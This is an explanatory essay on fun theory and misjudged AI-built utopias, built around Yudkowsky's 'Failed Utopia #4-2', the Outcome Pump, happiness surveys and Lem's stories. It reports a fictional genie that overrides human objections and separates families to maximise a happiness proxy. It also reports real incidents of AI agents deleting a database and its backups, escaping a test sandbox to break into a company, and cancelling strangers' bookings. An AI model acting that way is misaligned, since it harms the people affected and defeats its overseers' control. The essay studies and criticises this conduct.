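# Utopias built by AI that misjudge what people want, and what a livable utopia requires

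## What fun theory is and why paradises are hard to imagine

Fun theory is the study of what would make a life without want or danger worth living. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, named the theory and set it out in a series of blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. Writers had been describing perfect societies and afterlives for centuries, but Yudkowsky had in mind a paradise that a superintelligence might be able to build. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task.

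In this report, the designer of a world is whoever or whatever chooses its features, usually a superintelligence. A eutopia is a place that really is good to live in, rather than one that only looks perfect when described. A misjudged utopia is built to benefit its inhabitants but leaves out or overrides something they value. Unlike the tyrannies in most dystopian fiction, it can exist without anyone in charge wishing its people harm.

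People readily agree on what a better world would be rid of. George Orwell (1943), writing in the magazine *Tribune* as John Freeman, listed the evils that had vanished from the futures of the novelist H. G. Wells: ignorance, war, poverty, dirt, disease, hunger, fear and overwork. Orwell thought that everyone hopes for such a world, yet he could not think of anyone who wanted to live in one of Wells's utopias. He believed that the wish to avoid such a place had even become a political motive and one of the sources of Fascism. This is puzzling, because a world without these evils ought to attract people.

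### Two early explanations

More than forty years before Orwell, the psychologist and philosopher William James had the same reaction to a real place. His lecture "What Makes a Life Significant", printed in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (James, 1899), opens with his visit to Chautauqua, an adult-education assembly on a lake in upstate New York. He went for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week. The town had a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices, every kind of sport, daily lectures by distinguished men and constantly running soda fountains. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James was spellbound, but when he left he caught himself exclaiming "Ouf! what a relief!" and wishing for something savage, even something as bad as a massacre, to set the balance straight.

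James first thought that Chautauqua lacked danger and struggle. Good had won there so completely that no trace of the battle remained, and it seemed to him that people need to see the fight still going on to be moved. He took most of this back after he saw, from the train to Buffalo, a workman on the edge of a high iron framework. It struck him that he had been looking at life as a spectator, pining for heroism while other people practised it every day on bridges, on freight trains and in cattle yards. He then tried Tolstoy's opposite idea, that the patient labour of ordinary people gives life its worth. He gave that up too, at least as the whole answer, after quoting Walter Wyckoff, who had worked in a gang of unskilled labourers and described men who took no pride in the job and waited for the signal to quit. James concluded that a life has significance when someone combines an ideal that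 is new to them with courage and endurance in pursuing it. He held that this can happen under any outward conditions, and he supposed that the people at Chautauqua were also making some hidden inner effort of this kind.

James's visit is weaker evidence against paradise than his outburst alone suggests. He was a guest for seven days, enjoyed them, and felt revulsion only after he left. He did not ask the regular visitors how they felt in their tenth summer. His considered view is also milder than his first reaction. He thought culture and comfort were not enough by themselves, but he did not claim that they spoil a life.

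Orwell thought paradises are hard to imagine because people picture happiness by contrast with hardship. He considered Dickens almost alone among modern writers in making happiness convincing, and thought the Cratchits' Christmas in *A Christmas Carol* succeeds because they have enough to eat for once, the day comes only once a year, and the pawnshops are just outside. He noticed that people's idea of heaven depends on the hardships they face. Overworked and poor people pictured endless rest and streets of gold. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because spring meant fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. Without the hardship, such pictures seem dull. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. They try to prolong for ever something that was valuable only because it was temporary.

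Orwell ran together three claims: that writers fail to describe lasting happiness, that people perhaps cannot imagine it, and that people could not enjoy it if they had it. Nearly all his evidence is for the first. He cites Wells, William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, Voltaire, Rabelais and above all Swift, whose noble horses, the Houyhnhnms, live sensible lives without quarrels or passion and seem almost glad to die. These are good examples of dull books about contented beings, but they are weak evidence that such lives would be dull, because a story needs trouble to hold its readers and a life may not. For the third claim, Orwell mostly relied on his readers to agree that they would sicken of endless feasting within weeks. Many would agree, but feasting is a poor example of what a good world could offer.

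A less flattering explanation comes from the blog Overcoming Bias, quoted in Cold Takes' *Utopia Links*. It argues that when people talk about an ideal world, they name things like peace, prosperity and justice because these make a good impression, and that their attachment to such a world is "paper thin". A different part of the mind, which deals with what is near at hand, is more in touch with what they want. If this is right, fictional and theoretical paradises repel people because writers built them from what people say they want. This may also help explain the response Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, got when he used opinion polls to look for a utopia with broad appeal. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he reports that people were generally contemptuous of the idea and that some linked it with totalitarianism.

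### Yudkowsky's posts and the typical-day test

Yudkowsky first took up the question in *Fun Theory* (2002), which asked whether eternal life would be boring, whether people would ever run out of fun, and whether they would have to tamper with their own minds to enjoy, say, carving table legs for a thousand years. He proposed that one inexhaustible kind of fun would be enough, and suggested emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of problems that are really new to the person solving them. He had no mathematical proof that the supply would last. He also conceded that nobody could use the theory to write stories about such a life that present-day readers would enjoy, because human emotions are suited to a hostile universe.

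He later marked that page as obsolete and replaced it with the longer series. GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory*, an index of the posts, dates the first, "Visualizing Eutopia", to 16 December 2008 and the summary, "31 Laws of Fun", to 26 January 2009. Between them he published essays on challenge, novelty, choice, friendship and powerful guardians, and "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story about a machine-made paradise that its first inhabitant does not want. Others have since used his terms in research papers. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016), for example, uses Yudkowsky's term "fun space" for the set of all activities that are not boring, and discusses which parts of it different kinds of minds could reach.

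The series had several purposes, not all of them about AI. In his guide to the posts on LessWrong, a discussion site, Yudkowsky complained that opponents of longer lifespans, and sometimes of progress altogether, treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument, and he wanted to answer them. He also feared that people would stop working for a better future if nobody could picture one worth having. He meant to challenge theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil, by arguing that if we can describe how a benevolently designed world would differ from ours, then ours is evidently not such a world. *Seq Rerun The Uses of Fun (Theory)* describes the last purpose as "appreciating the great complexity of our values", since an AI has to suit all of those values to play a good part in the future.

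All of these arguments rest on what readers would, on reflection, want for themselves and for others. Yudkowsky claimed no other authority, so the theory cannot settle a disagreement with a reader who reflects carefully and still wants something else.

The most useful tool in the series is probably the first of the 31 laws. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky (2009) advised anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while, rather than the moment of hearing the good news. His example is a tired, poor peasant who learns that in Heaven he will never have to work again and that the streets are gold. The peasant compares this news with the morning he has just spent in the field. Two months later he no longer makes that comparison, and the quality of his life depends on what Heaven gives him to do each day, which the news didn't cover. *Seq Rerun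 Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a summary of the post behind this law, puts the typical day ten years on.

This test resolves part of Orwell's puzzle. A list of abolished evils is good news, and everyone can want each item on it, but the list doesn't describe what an ordinary day would be like.

Some evidence supports the idea that people misjudge the ordinary day. The economics paper *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities* cites Schkade and Kahneman's finding that people who think about living in California expect to be significantly happier there, mainly because of the climate, while people who live there are no happier than anyone else. One likely reason is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to drift back towards their earlier level after a change. If people overestimate how much a change of circumstances will matter, they may overestimate how dreary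 a strange new world would be, as well as how delightful. A utopia that sounds dull to a visitor could therefore suit its residents well enough.

The second law rules out filling utopia with things that people think they should enjoy but don't. Yudkowsky's example was endless hymn-singing in Heaven. A reader who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the main description of Heaven, in the last two chapters of Revelation, is largely symbolic, that the hymns appear in an earlier chapter, and that he could recall no promise of never having to work. Another reader answered that the hymn-singing Heaven is still the one most people have heard of. Both seem right. The law applies to the popular picture of Heaven, but it is no objection to the beliefs of people who never held that picture.

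### Why a powerful machine raises the stakes

When a human planner misjudges what people want, those people complain, break the rules, vote the planner out or leave, as James did by catching a train. The planner eventually has to take notice because he needs their labour and taxes. Planners also work slowly and in one place at a time, so neighbours can see the result and choose not to copy it.

A superintelligence in the planner's place might face none of this. It would not need anyone's labour. It could foresee and prevent resistance, and it could act everywhere at once, leaving people nowhere to move to. It could also alter the inhabitants until they stopped objecting, which would remove the clearest sign of a mistake. People could still fix a bad first design if the superintelligence's makers had limited its power or built it to accept correction. The worry is that the makers might fail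 to do this, and people would then be stuck with that design.

This makes Orwell's own solution look less safe. He advised socialists to aim at human brotherhood, treat happiness as a by-product, and leave the details of the good society to the people who would live in it. That is sensible advice for a political movement, which can take a first step and then reconsider, but it does not help someone who must give a machine its goal in advance if the machine will pursue that goal to the end without checking with anyone again.

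Yudkowsky's guide adds another reason to expect error, which is that many different properties make a life worth living, so the target is narrow. A galaxy arranged by a machine with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly look worthless to us. A misjudged utopia would come much closer, because its designer at least aimed at human good. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Fun Theory* describes a common mistake, in which someone picks a single human value, such as pleasure, and proposes to maximise it alone. It also claims that the future will probably be very unpleasant if almost any element of our values is absent, but its argument doesn't support a claim that strong. By James's first account, Chautauqua had no struggle in it at all, and it still charmed him for a week. An omission that makes a holiday a little flat might or might not become unbearable over a lifetime with no exit, and we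 can only find out by looking at the particular value.

### What could count as evidence

Yudkowsky offered the 31 laws as advice to "the would-be author or futurist". He did not derive them from experiments, and he left satisfying them all at once as an exercise for the reader. He also did not claim that the list was complete, and remarked that he had not happened to write about humour. Some of the laws apply only to novelists. A real designer might abolish pain entirely, or change people so that they no longer minded living beside far superior beings, but Yudkowsky thought no story for a human audience could do either.

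The laws also differ in what could show them to be wrong. One is that extra options can leave people worse off. Experiments and surveys can test this psychological claim, although their subjects live in the present world and have jobs and bills. Another is that people should make their own destinies. Measuring mood can't settle that, because someone might value running their own life even if it made them less happy. The relevant evidence is argument, and what people still want after thinking through hard cases. Real communities and people freed from some ordinary burden can show how well a partial paradise holds up over the years, though people usually chose to enter such communities and could leave them. Fiction is good at revealing a missing value because it shows what readers recoil from when they look in from outside, as James did on the train to Buffalo.

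## How a wish for happiness goes wrong

Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) describes a world whose designer wanted only to make people happy. His machine does what he built it to do, without breaking down or turning on him, so the mistake must be in what he asked for.

### One wish and 107 precautions

Stephen Grass, a married man with a daughter, wakes in a windowless stone cell. He weighs less than he should, a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is gone. A weeping woman, who was born five minutes ago and is more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, insists that she had nothing to do with it. A withered figure appears and explains the situation in the form of a fairy tale.

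The story begins with a fool who was almost wise and who found a lamp with an infant genie inside. The woman explains that the genie is a self-improving artificial intelligence that someone programmed wrongly. The fool raised the genie for years and prepared a single wish, that people should be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others. He taught it that unearned wealth drags people down, that hard work raises them, and that love outlasts possessions. He also built it never to want to lie, to arrange people's lives for them or, above all, to tamper with a human mind. He gave it 107 precautions. Then the genie grew up sooner than he expected, within about three hours.

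The adult machine has stopped Stephen's ageing, made his body heal from any injury, and put guards in the air to prevent killing. Food is easy to gather, and cake is now good for him. He and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology for themselves. The machine has also concluded that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, because what each sex wants differs too much from what the other is. It could close that gap only by altering people's minds, which it will not do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to another world far away. It has created conscious partners for both, designed to suit the people they will live with, and it calls the men's partners verthandi. It expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week.

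When Stephen protests, the machine replies that it can already predict every argument he will make. It also knows exactly how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen all this, "but I was not programmed to care". Its maker understood that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, so none of the 107 precautions lets an objection stop it. Stephen asks it to die. It tells him that about 89.8% of the human species has now asked the same, and that one of the precautions takes effect at 90%. Moments later it vanishes, but everything it has done stays in place. Stephen walks out under the night sky of Mars, sees the Earth as a blue spark, says his wife's name and vomits.

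Happiness is a proxy here, a measurable stand-in that the machine pursues in place of what people really value. In ordinary life it is a decent proxy, since good marriages and happy people tend to go together, but the machine found a way to raise happiness that breaks this connection. The list of prohibitions did not help, because the machine's maker never thought to forbid moving half of humanity to another planet. Stephen has lost the chance to keep faith with particular people, and any say in whether to leave them. If the goal or the list had included either of these, the machine would have had to find a different plan.

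The precautions also shaped the result. The machine could not adjust people's minds to suit their marriages, so it replaced the marriages. It had a rule against arranging lives like flowers, yet it separated the whole species by sex, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain why. Presumably the rule put into the machine was narrower than its maker intended, which is a different failure from leaving a rule out.

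The shutdown rule also fails because it depends on how people react after the event. One reader asked why a machine that could predict everything would let itself reach the limit. Another answered that a bare rule to stop under some condition doesn't make the machine avoid that condition. If so, nothing discouraged it from finishing its work quickly and then switching off. Another reader proposed lowering the threshold to 70% or 50%, but the machine would then have shut down only a little earlier, when the men were already on Mars.

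### Why a longer list does not help

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky had already explained why such lists fail, using a mindless device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. The device does not understand English, so he gives it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. A burning beam then falls on him before he can press the button that registers regret, because the device also steers away from futures in which anyone presses it.

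If the man had forbidden explosions, his mother might have fallen from an upstairs window and broken her neck instead. He could forbid that too, but each new clause deals with one disaster that someone has already imagined. Someone who hears "get my mother out" never considers blowing up the building, so the instruction sounds much safer than it is.

Ruling out every route that kills the mother would still not be enough. The son also cares about her health and whether the rescue terrifies her. He would let the family dog die to save her but would rather it lived. He would presumably want to know who else might be hurt. Yudkowsky thought a finite description could cover all such judgements but would be long, and concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all of the wisher's values would need no instruction except to do whatever the wisher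 ought to wish for. This idea is close to coherent extrapolated volition, the goal Yudkowsky proposed for an AI.

One reader objected that the disaster depends on how the son set the device. Suppose his mother has a one in ten chance of being rescued by firefighters and a one in ten thousand chance of being blown out of the building by a gas main. If the device only keeps resetting until she is outside, by whatever route, a rescue is a thousand times likelier than an explosion. The device produces the explosion only because the son asked for as much distance as possible. This good objection suggests that a crude goal is much less dangerous when the machine accepts any ordinary way of reaching it than when it searches for the most extreme one. The genie in the story does the latter, since it rejects "somewhat happy" in favour of "most happy".

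### When a small omission ruins everything

When a proxy for happiness omits something people value, a designer who follows it can neglect that thing entirely. Suppose a designer has 100 units of effort to divide among five goods: health, safety, pleasure, interesting work and keeping one's family. The proxy counts only the first four. These matter equally and each has diminishing returns, so the designer gives 25 units to each and none to keeping one's family.

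The loss depends on how the goods combine. If the true value of a life is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, the designer's plan scores 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 0 = 20. An equal split of 20 units each scores about 22.4, so leaving out one of the five goods lowers the value by roughly 11%. If the true value is the five amounts multiplied together, the plan scores zero, while the equal split scores 3.2 million.

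| Units for each counted good | Units for family | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 23.75 | 5 | 21.7 | 1.59 million |
| 22.2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 2.71 million |
| 20 | 20 | 22.4 | 3.2 million |

The middle rows matter most for the claim that tiny errors are fatal. Under the product rule, a designer who reserves just five units for the family gets half of the best possible value, and one who gives it about half as much as each of the other goods gets 85%. So undervaluing something is far less serious than forgetting it. A larger budget doesn't help a designer who forgets the family, because the product is still zero.

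The argument that a small omission ruins everything therefore holds when people cannot do without the missing good, however much they have of the others, and the machine provides none of it. The example also assumes that the goods compete for the same resources, which they often don't. Healthy people with free time make friends whether or not a planner has counted friendship, and a planner who ignores friendship may not interfere with it. In the example, however, the machine separated Stephen's family to raise the score.

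The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the general form of this argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky had claimed that value is fragile, so that losing a single dimension of it can leave the whole future worthless. His examples were futures without boredom, contact with reality or consciousness. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are very particular kinds of slight difference. Each example removes one dimension completely, which would be a zero in the table.

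Yudkowsky sometimes made the stronger claim that as one altered an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting world would fall rapidly. The best support Carlsmith could find for this is an idea called extremal Goodhart. A proxy and the true standard may agree closely on familiar options because both grew out of familiar cases. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of options, where the two may no longer agree. The option that scores highest on the proxy may then be no better than a random one by the true standard.

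Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because someone still has to show when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that humans differ from one another. Some of his friends would accept a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky considers a disaster, and two people who both want to maximise pleasure may define it slightly differently. If every small difference were fatal, nobody could trust anyone else with great power, or even trust their own future self after reading a persuasive book. Carlsmith expects that many people would do far better than that. His point weakens the claim that any small difference is fatal, but it does not help a designer who has left out something essential.

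### Readers who would rather live there

The story's readers disagreed about whether losing one's family reduces the value of a life or cancels it. Many said they would choose the genie's world over ours. It had no ageing, murder or hunger, and it offered everyone an ideal partner. One reader called it an "epic improvement" on the present. Another argued, in economists' terms, that some people would lose but the winners would gain so much that they could in principle compensate the losers.

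Other readers thought of people the machine had overlooked. One expected to be in her fifties or sixties when the two halves of humanity met again, and saw no reason she would have stopped missing her father. Some asked what had become of gay people, and of friendships between men and women. One reader found the promised reunion the most horrifying part, because by the time people could build a spaceship, they would be too contented to want to leave.

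Yudkowsky found readers' enthusiasm for the genie's world a little shocking. He suspected them of being contrary and thought they would have attacked the same world if he had presented it as a success. But he also said he would probably press a button to exchange our world for it, since people are dying now and the exchange would leave more time for a better attempt. The disagreement was smaller than it looked, because admirers were comparing the genie's world with the present or with human extinction, while he called it a failure compared with what a superintelligence could have made. A misjudged utopia can be better than the world it replaces, which makes the mistake harder to recognise.

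The comments show that intelligent readers can see the same omission as anything from a modest loss to a catastrophe, so a designer cannot settle the matter by asking what "people" think. The comments are not a survey, though, and people who already had a happy marriage had more to lose than people who were single.

A later reader objected to the story's treatment of women. He said it seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that men and women have no use for each other apart from romance. He wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about his friends who are girls. Yet neither the superintelligence nor Stephen mentions a female colleague or teammate, and some commenters had praised the result as a utopia. Defenders replied that the machine does not speak for the author and that the story is meant to show its blindness. They added that the scene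 lasts perhaps ten minutes and shows one man in shock. Yudkowsky said that he had imagined the verthandi with personalities of their own, and that men would sometimes reject them and they would move on, but that most of this background had not mattered to the plot.

The defenders are right that the story does not endorse the machine, and that romance is not the only tie at stake, since Stephen also loses his daughter. But the complaint still holds, because the machine can predict every objection and yet talks only about couples, as does Stephen in nearly all his replies. This also weakens the story as an argument, since the machine's claim that everyone will be happier within a week is much harder to believe once mothers, brothers and old friends are considered. Creating a woman to suit one particular man raises separate moral problems, which the story barely addresses.

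### How much happiness people ask for

The programmer assumed that people want as much happiness as they can get. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested that assumption in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018). In their first study, 2,392 adults from an online panel in nine countries and regions chose their ideal levels of several good things on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 0 meant only sadness and 100 meant only happiness.

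Most answers about people's own lives fell between 70 and 80. Hornsey told Medical Xpress that participants "wanted about 75% of a good thing" (*Around the world, people have surprisingly modest notions of the 'ideal' life*, 2018). Fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness, while more than a third did so for health. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers. When participants were asked how long they would like to live if they aged normally, the median answer was 90 years. With a magic pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and 29% wanted to live for ever.

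The answers varied by culture. The researchers had predicted more modest ideals in places where traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism treat opposites as belonging together. The average personal ideal was about 74 in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, compared with 80 in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. The two groups' ideals for society did not reliably differ. A second study covered 27 countries, and Medical Xpress put its sample at 5,650 people. Its national averages for personal ideals ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. The median lifespan people wanted with the youth pill ranged from 100 years in several Asian countries to 500 in Spain and Peru.

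Other surveys had similar results. Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* describes a 2020 analysis of 13,000 people in 49 countries, in which nearly all (97%) wanted to be at least a little happy but only 15% gave the maximum as their ideal. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed data from 61 countries and concluded that the wish for maximum happiness is especially characteristic of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They also criticise psychologists' habit of treating meaning, harmony and spirituality as valuable only so far as they make people happier. Yudkowsky's programmer believed nearly the same thing, that the wish for happiness contained all the others. Krys and colleagues propose instead that happiness is one of several parts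 of well-being, and that its importance varies between people and cultures.

It is less clear how a designer should use these numbers. A person who picks 75 on the happiness scale may want their feelings to fit events, so that they grieve at a funeral, or may just dislike extreme answers. Such a person is not asking to be miserable for a quarter of their life. A dislike of extreme answers can't be the whole explanation, because so many people chose 100 for health. All of them were judging from their present lives, so they may be as wrong about permanent happiness as people are about moving to California.

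The surveys do count against a machine that maximizes happiness. They fit better with what Carlsmith calls saturation, in which someone's demand for a good levels off once they have enough, leaving room for other aims. A genie whose happiness goal saturated in this way might have judged Stephen's marriage good enough and left it alone.

### Genies and present language models

The Outcome Pump cannot understand a sentence, whereas a language model such as ChatGPT usually grasps what a person means even when the wording is poor. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan think the genie comparison still applies. Their *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) describes three incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps using real accounts. One agent ran into a problem in a routine job and deleted a company's database and all its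 backups. During a hacking test, an unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated environment and broke into another company, by Schneier and Raghavan's account to steal the answers. A third agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

Schneier and Raghavan's examples do not establish their conclusion that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated conditions that make a request sensible. An agent might cancel a stranger's booking because it doesn't recognize that its user would mind, or it might recognize this but not have been trained to take it into account. One could investigate this by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the user would approve. If it reliably answers no but still cancels bookings, a lack of understanding is a poor explanation.

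Readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" had argued about the same distinction years earlier. One said that a machine able to interpret ordinary speech would also pick up the obvious implications of a request, since no natural boundary separates the two. Another replied that understanding the implications and caring about them are different things. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a note added to his Outcome Pump essay in May 2024, after people had cited the essay as a prediction that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. He said that he had never meant this, and that the essay was about how much a machine would have to want, however well it understood people. Stephen's genie, which knows everything he would say, fits this account better than the Outcome Pump does.

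Present models also differ from both fictional devices in how people use them. The genie had one goal, developed in an afternoon and rearranged humanity before anyone could respond. Companies release models, discover faults and retrain them, so they get many chances to correct a bad goal. This has limits, since retraining the agent would not bring back the deleted backups. Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant, which they call a genie coefficient. Their essay reports no results, and a single number would not distinguish an agent that misunderstands from one that understands but carries on anyway.

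Other researchers want to replace the proxy. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) criticize developers for judging AI by measures like engagement, productivity and financial return, which are poor indicators of whether people's lives are going well. They cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that flattered them to different degrees. People with the more flattering chatbots were more likely to come back for further conversations, which a company that counted only return visits would have considered a success, but they also became less satisfied with their face-to-face social life.

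Ruan and colleagues propose to measure physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being instead. They would combine questionnaires with records of behaviour and circumstances, and compare an AI system's benefits with its drawbacks and risks. They also want safeguards to prevent a large gain in one kind of well-being from hiding a serious loss in another. In the arithmetic above, this means rejecting any plan that provides none of one good, however much it provides of the others. This is a sensible way to avoid neglecting a good, provided that the good is among those being measured.

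Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works. Ruan and colleagues have not calibrated its weights or tested it in the field, and they say explicitly that they do not offer it as a goal for an AI to pursue on its own. They note that other researchers have begun to score language models' answers on dimensions of flourishing, but that this work does not yet account for wider effects on society or the costs of using the system.

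Stephen's case shows how hard it would be to choose the right measures. Suppose officials had visited Mars a month after the genie vanished and asked the men how satisfied they were with their closest relationships. If the genie's forecast was right, the relational score would have risen, along with the physical and emotional ones, and safeguards against a loss under any of these headings would not have triggered. Ruan and colleagues include agency in their description of flourishing, but it is not one of the six headings. To detect what went wrong, the officials would have needed to know whom each man had wanted to live with before the move, and whether anyone had asked him.

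## Changing the people instead of the world

A designer told to satisfy people can change what they want instead of changing the world. The genie that sent Stephen Grass to Mars could have left him at home and adjusted him and his wife until they suited each other. Only its maker's rule against tampering with minds prevented this.

Changing people may take fewer resources than changing the world. Suppose a thousand people want a house by the sea and the coast has room for a hundred. The designer could build artificial islands or make nine hundred people prefer the hills. If its score depends only on how satisfied everyone is afterwards, both plans score the same, but changing people's preferences takes fewer resources. The designer could use even fewer by giving people a single wish that almost any surroundings would meet.

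The extreme version is wireheading, which means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, whatever happens in the world. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and found that the rats would repeatedly press a lever for a pulse of current. In later experiments some rats kept pressing while they starved. An AI designer that measured welfare by counting lever presses would rate these rats' lives as excellent. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that some electrodes of this kind produce craving with little enjoyment, so lever presses may be a poor measure even if only pleasure matters.

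### The Super Happy People's offer

In Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), aliens want to change humanity out of kindness. A human spaceship meets two other species at an exploding star. The Babyeaters are crystalline beings who eat most of their own conscious children and consider this central to morality. The much more advanced Super Happy People have removed suffering from their own lives and cannot bear it in others. They are horrified that human parents let their children feel pain, much as the humans are horrified by the Babyeaters.

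In the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, the Super Happy People propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only infants that had not yet become conscious. Humans would lose pain and several kinds of emotional distress, but would also acquire a taste for eating such infants. The Super Happy People would take on some of the others' values in return. They are strong enough to impose this plan whether or not the others agree. In one ending humanity submits, and in the other the crew destroys a star, killing fifteen billion people, to stop the Super Happy People from reaching the rest of humanity.

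Some readers thought the change sounded much better than fifteen billion deaths. A contributor to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argued that the usual case against wireheading does not apply to these aliens, because they have friends, make new things and explore. They came to the star because they noticed a disturbance in the routes between stars, and they were delighted to find strangers. This is a good defence of the aliens' own way of life, but it does not show that humans would still have a life like that after the operation, or that the aliens had any right to perform it.

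The aliens' best argument is about children. An adult may believe that grief has taught her something and want to keep the capacity for it, but a toddler with a burned hand has no such view, and her parents decide for her that pain is part of a human life. One reader, in *Seq Rerun Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, thought the humans should have started by asking for the aliens' ability to share other people's feelings. Parents who could feel their children's pain might understand the aliens' argument.

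They might, but the gift would change the people judging the offer. If they then accepted, we could not easily tell whether they had understood something new or had just become more like the aliens.

### Trurl's happy beings

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already treated the subject as comedy in his stories about Trurl and Klapaucius, robot engineers who can build almost anything. In one tale, retold in *Futurologie und Pessimismus* (Gräfrath, 2003), Klapaucius goes looking for the most highly developed civilization in the universe. He finds a few hundred beings lying on jewelled cushions in a desert full of rubbish, scratching themselves and picking their noses.

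Klapaucius refuses to believe that nobody can make others happy. A machine from this civilization tells him that its people have tried 64,513 times. Apparently they would first have to change the character of anyone they wanted to help, which they rejected as psychic murder because it would replace that being with a different one. The machine also dismisses the idea of creating a new universe full of contented creatures, because creatures that do not exist do not need help.

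A hermit called Bonhomius then tries a smaller change. He puts Altruizine in a town's drinking water to make everyone kind. The drug transmits each person's feelings to everyone within four hundred paces. Six thugs hold down an old man and pull out his teeth one by one until they find the one that has been hurting them all. A crowd in tears throws stones at a widow and drives her out of town because her neighbours cannot stand feeling her grief. The drug makes people want the pain to stop, but it does not make them care about the person in pain, and driving the widow out is quicker than consoling her.

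Trurl makes his own attempt in "Experimenta Felicitologica", which Lem published in 1971 and which appeared in English as *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*. He complains that he and Klapaucius have made peace between kingdoms and defeated tyrants but have never produced absolute happiness. Klapaucius reminds him of Bonhomius and advises him to be content with easing life's cares and seeing justice done. Trurl decides instead to build new beings whose only function is to be happy. As Gräfrath recounts, Klapaucius replies that the bliss of new beings cannot make up for the torments others have suffered, and that Trurl must first prove that existing is better than not existing.

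Trurl's first creation is a machine that takes delight in whatever it sees. It would enjoy watching a beating as much as a sunrise, and would have no reason to stop the beating. He also invents a unit of happiness, the hed, which is the relief a person feels on removing a nail from his boot after walking four miles with it. *Measure happiness* (Sierotowicz and Sierotowicz, 2024) develops a mathematical model from Lem's definition. The model describes how intensely one person feels happiness in different situations, and does not compare happiness between people. Lem's joke resembles Orwell's remark about toothache, because someone who never has a nail in his boot cannot feel that relief. Trurl then makes miniature societies, which all turn out badly, and finally asks his dead teacher for advice.

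Lem chose these failures for their comedy, so they are poor evidence of how often such projects would fail. His distinction between altering people and creating them is more useful. Trurl's new beings had no earlier wishes for him to override. The charge of psychic murder applies only to people who already exist, and it cannot cover every large change to them. Most people at forty have little in common with the child they were at six, and nobody considers the teaching that helped change them a form of murder.

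### Sour grapes and the two selves

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined a subtler kind of change, the adaptive preference, which a person forms by fitting their wants to what is available. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used adaptive preferences to argue against the utilitarian idea that a society should satisfy as many wants as possible. By that standard, a fox who no longer wants the grapes loses nothing when someone else eats them all. Elster thought it mattered how the fox had stopped wanting them.

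Elster did not condemn every change of this sort. The fox adapts without noticing, whereas a person may deliberately train herself to want what she can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He also distinguished adaptation from learning. A villager who moves to a city and learns to appreciate it will probably still appreciate it when she is free to return. If she liked the city only because she had no alternative, the liking will probably fade once she has one. This test is helpful in ordinary life, but a designer who can rewrite minds could defeat it by making the new preference permanent.

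A small example shows why the problem is hard. Ana lives among her friends in world A. In world B she would sit alone and sort coloured beads, which would take far fewer resources to arrange. The designer can alter her so that her ratings of the two worlds change as follows.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before the change | 8 | 3 |
| Ana after the change | 4 | 9 |

If only the later Ana counts, the designer should alter her and give her the beads, because she will then rate her life 9, while an unaltered Ana in world A would rate hers 8. The designer could also replace world B with an empty cell and make her rate that 10. This rule permits any alteration that the person approves of afterward.

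If only the earlier Ana's ratings count, world B scores 3 and she stays with her friends. The rule looks right in this case but wrong in others. Suppose Ana is nine years old, world A is afternoons of cartoons, world B is afternoons of playing the cello, and the alteration is six years of music lessons. Her ratings could be exactly the same, so the rule would forbid the lessons. It would also forbid arguing an adult out of a prejudice she wants to keep.

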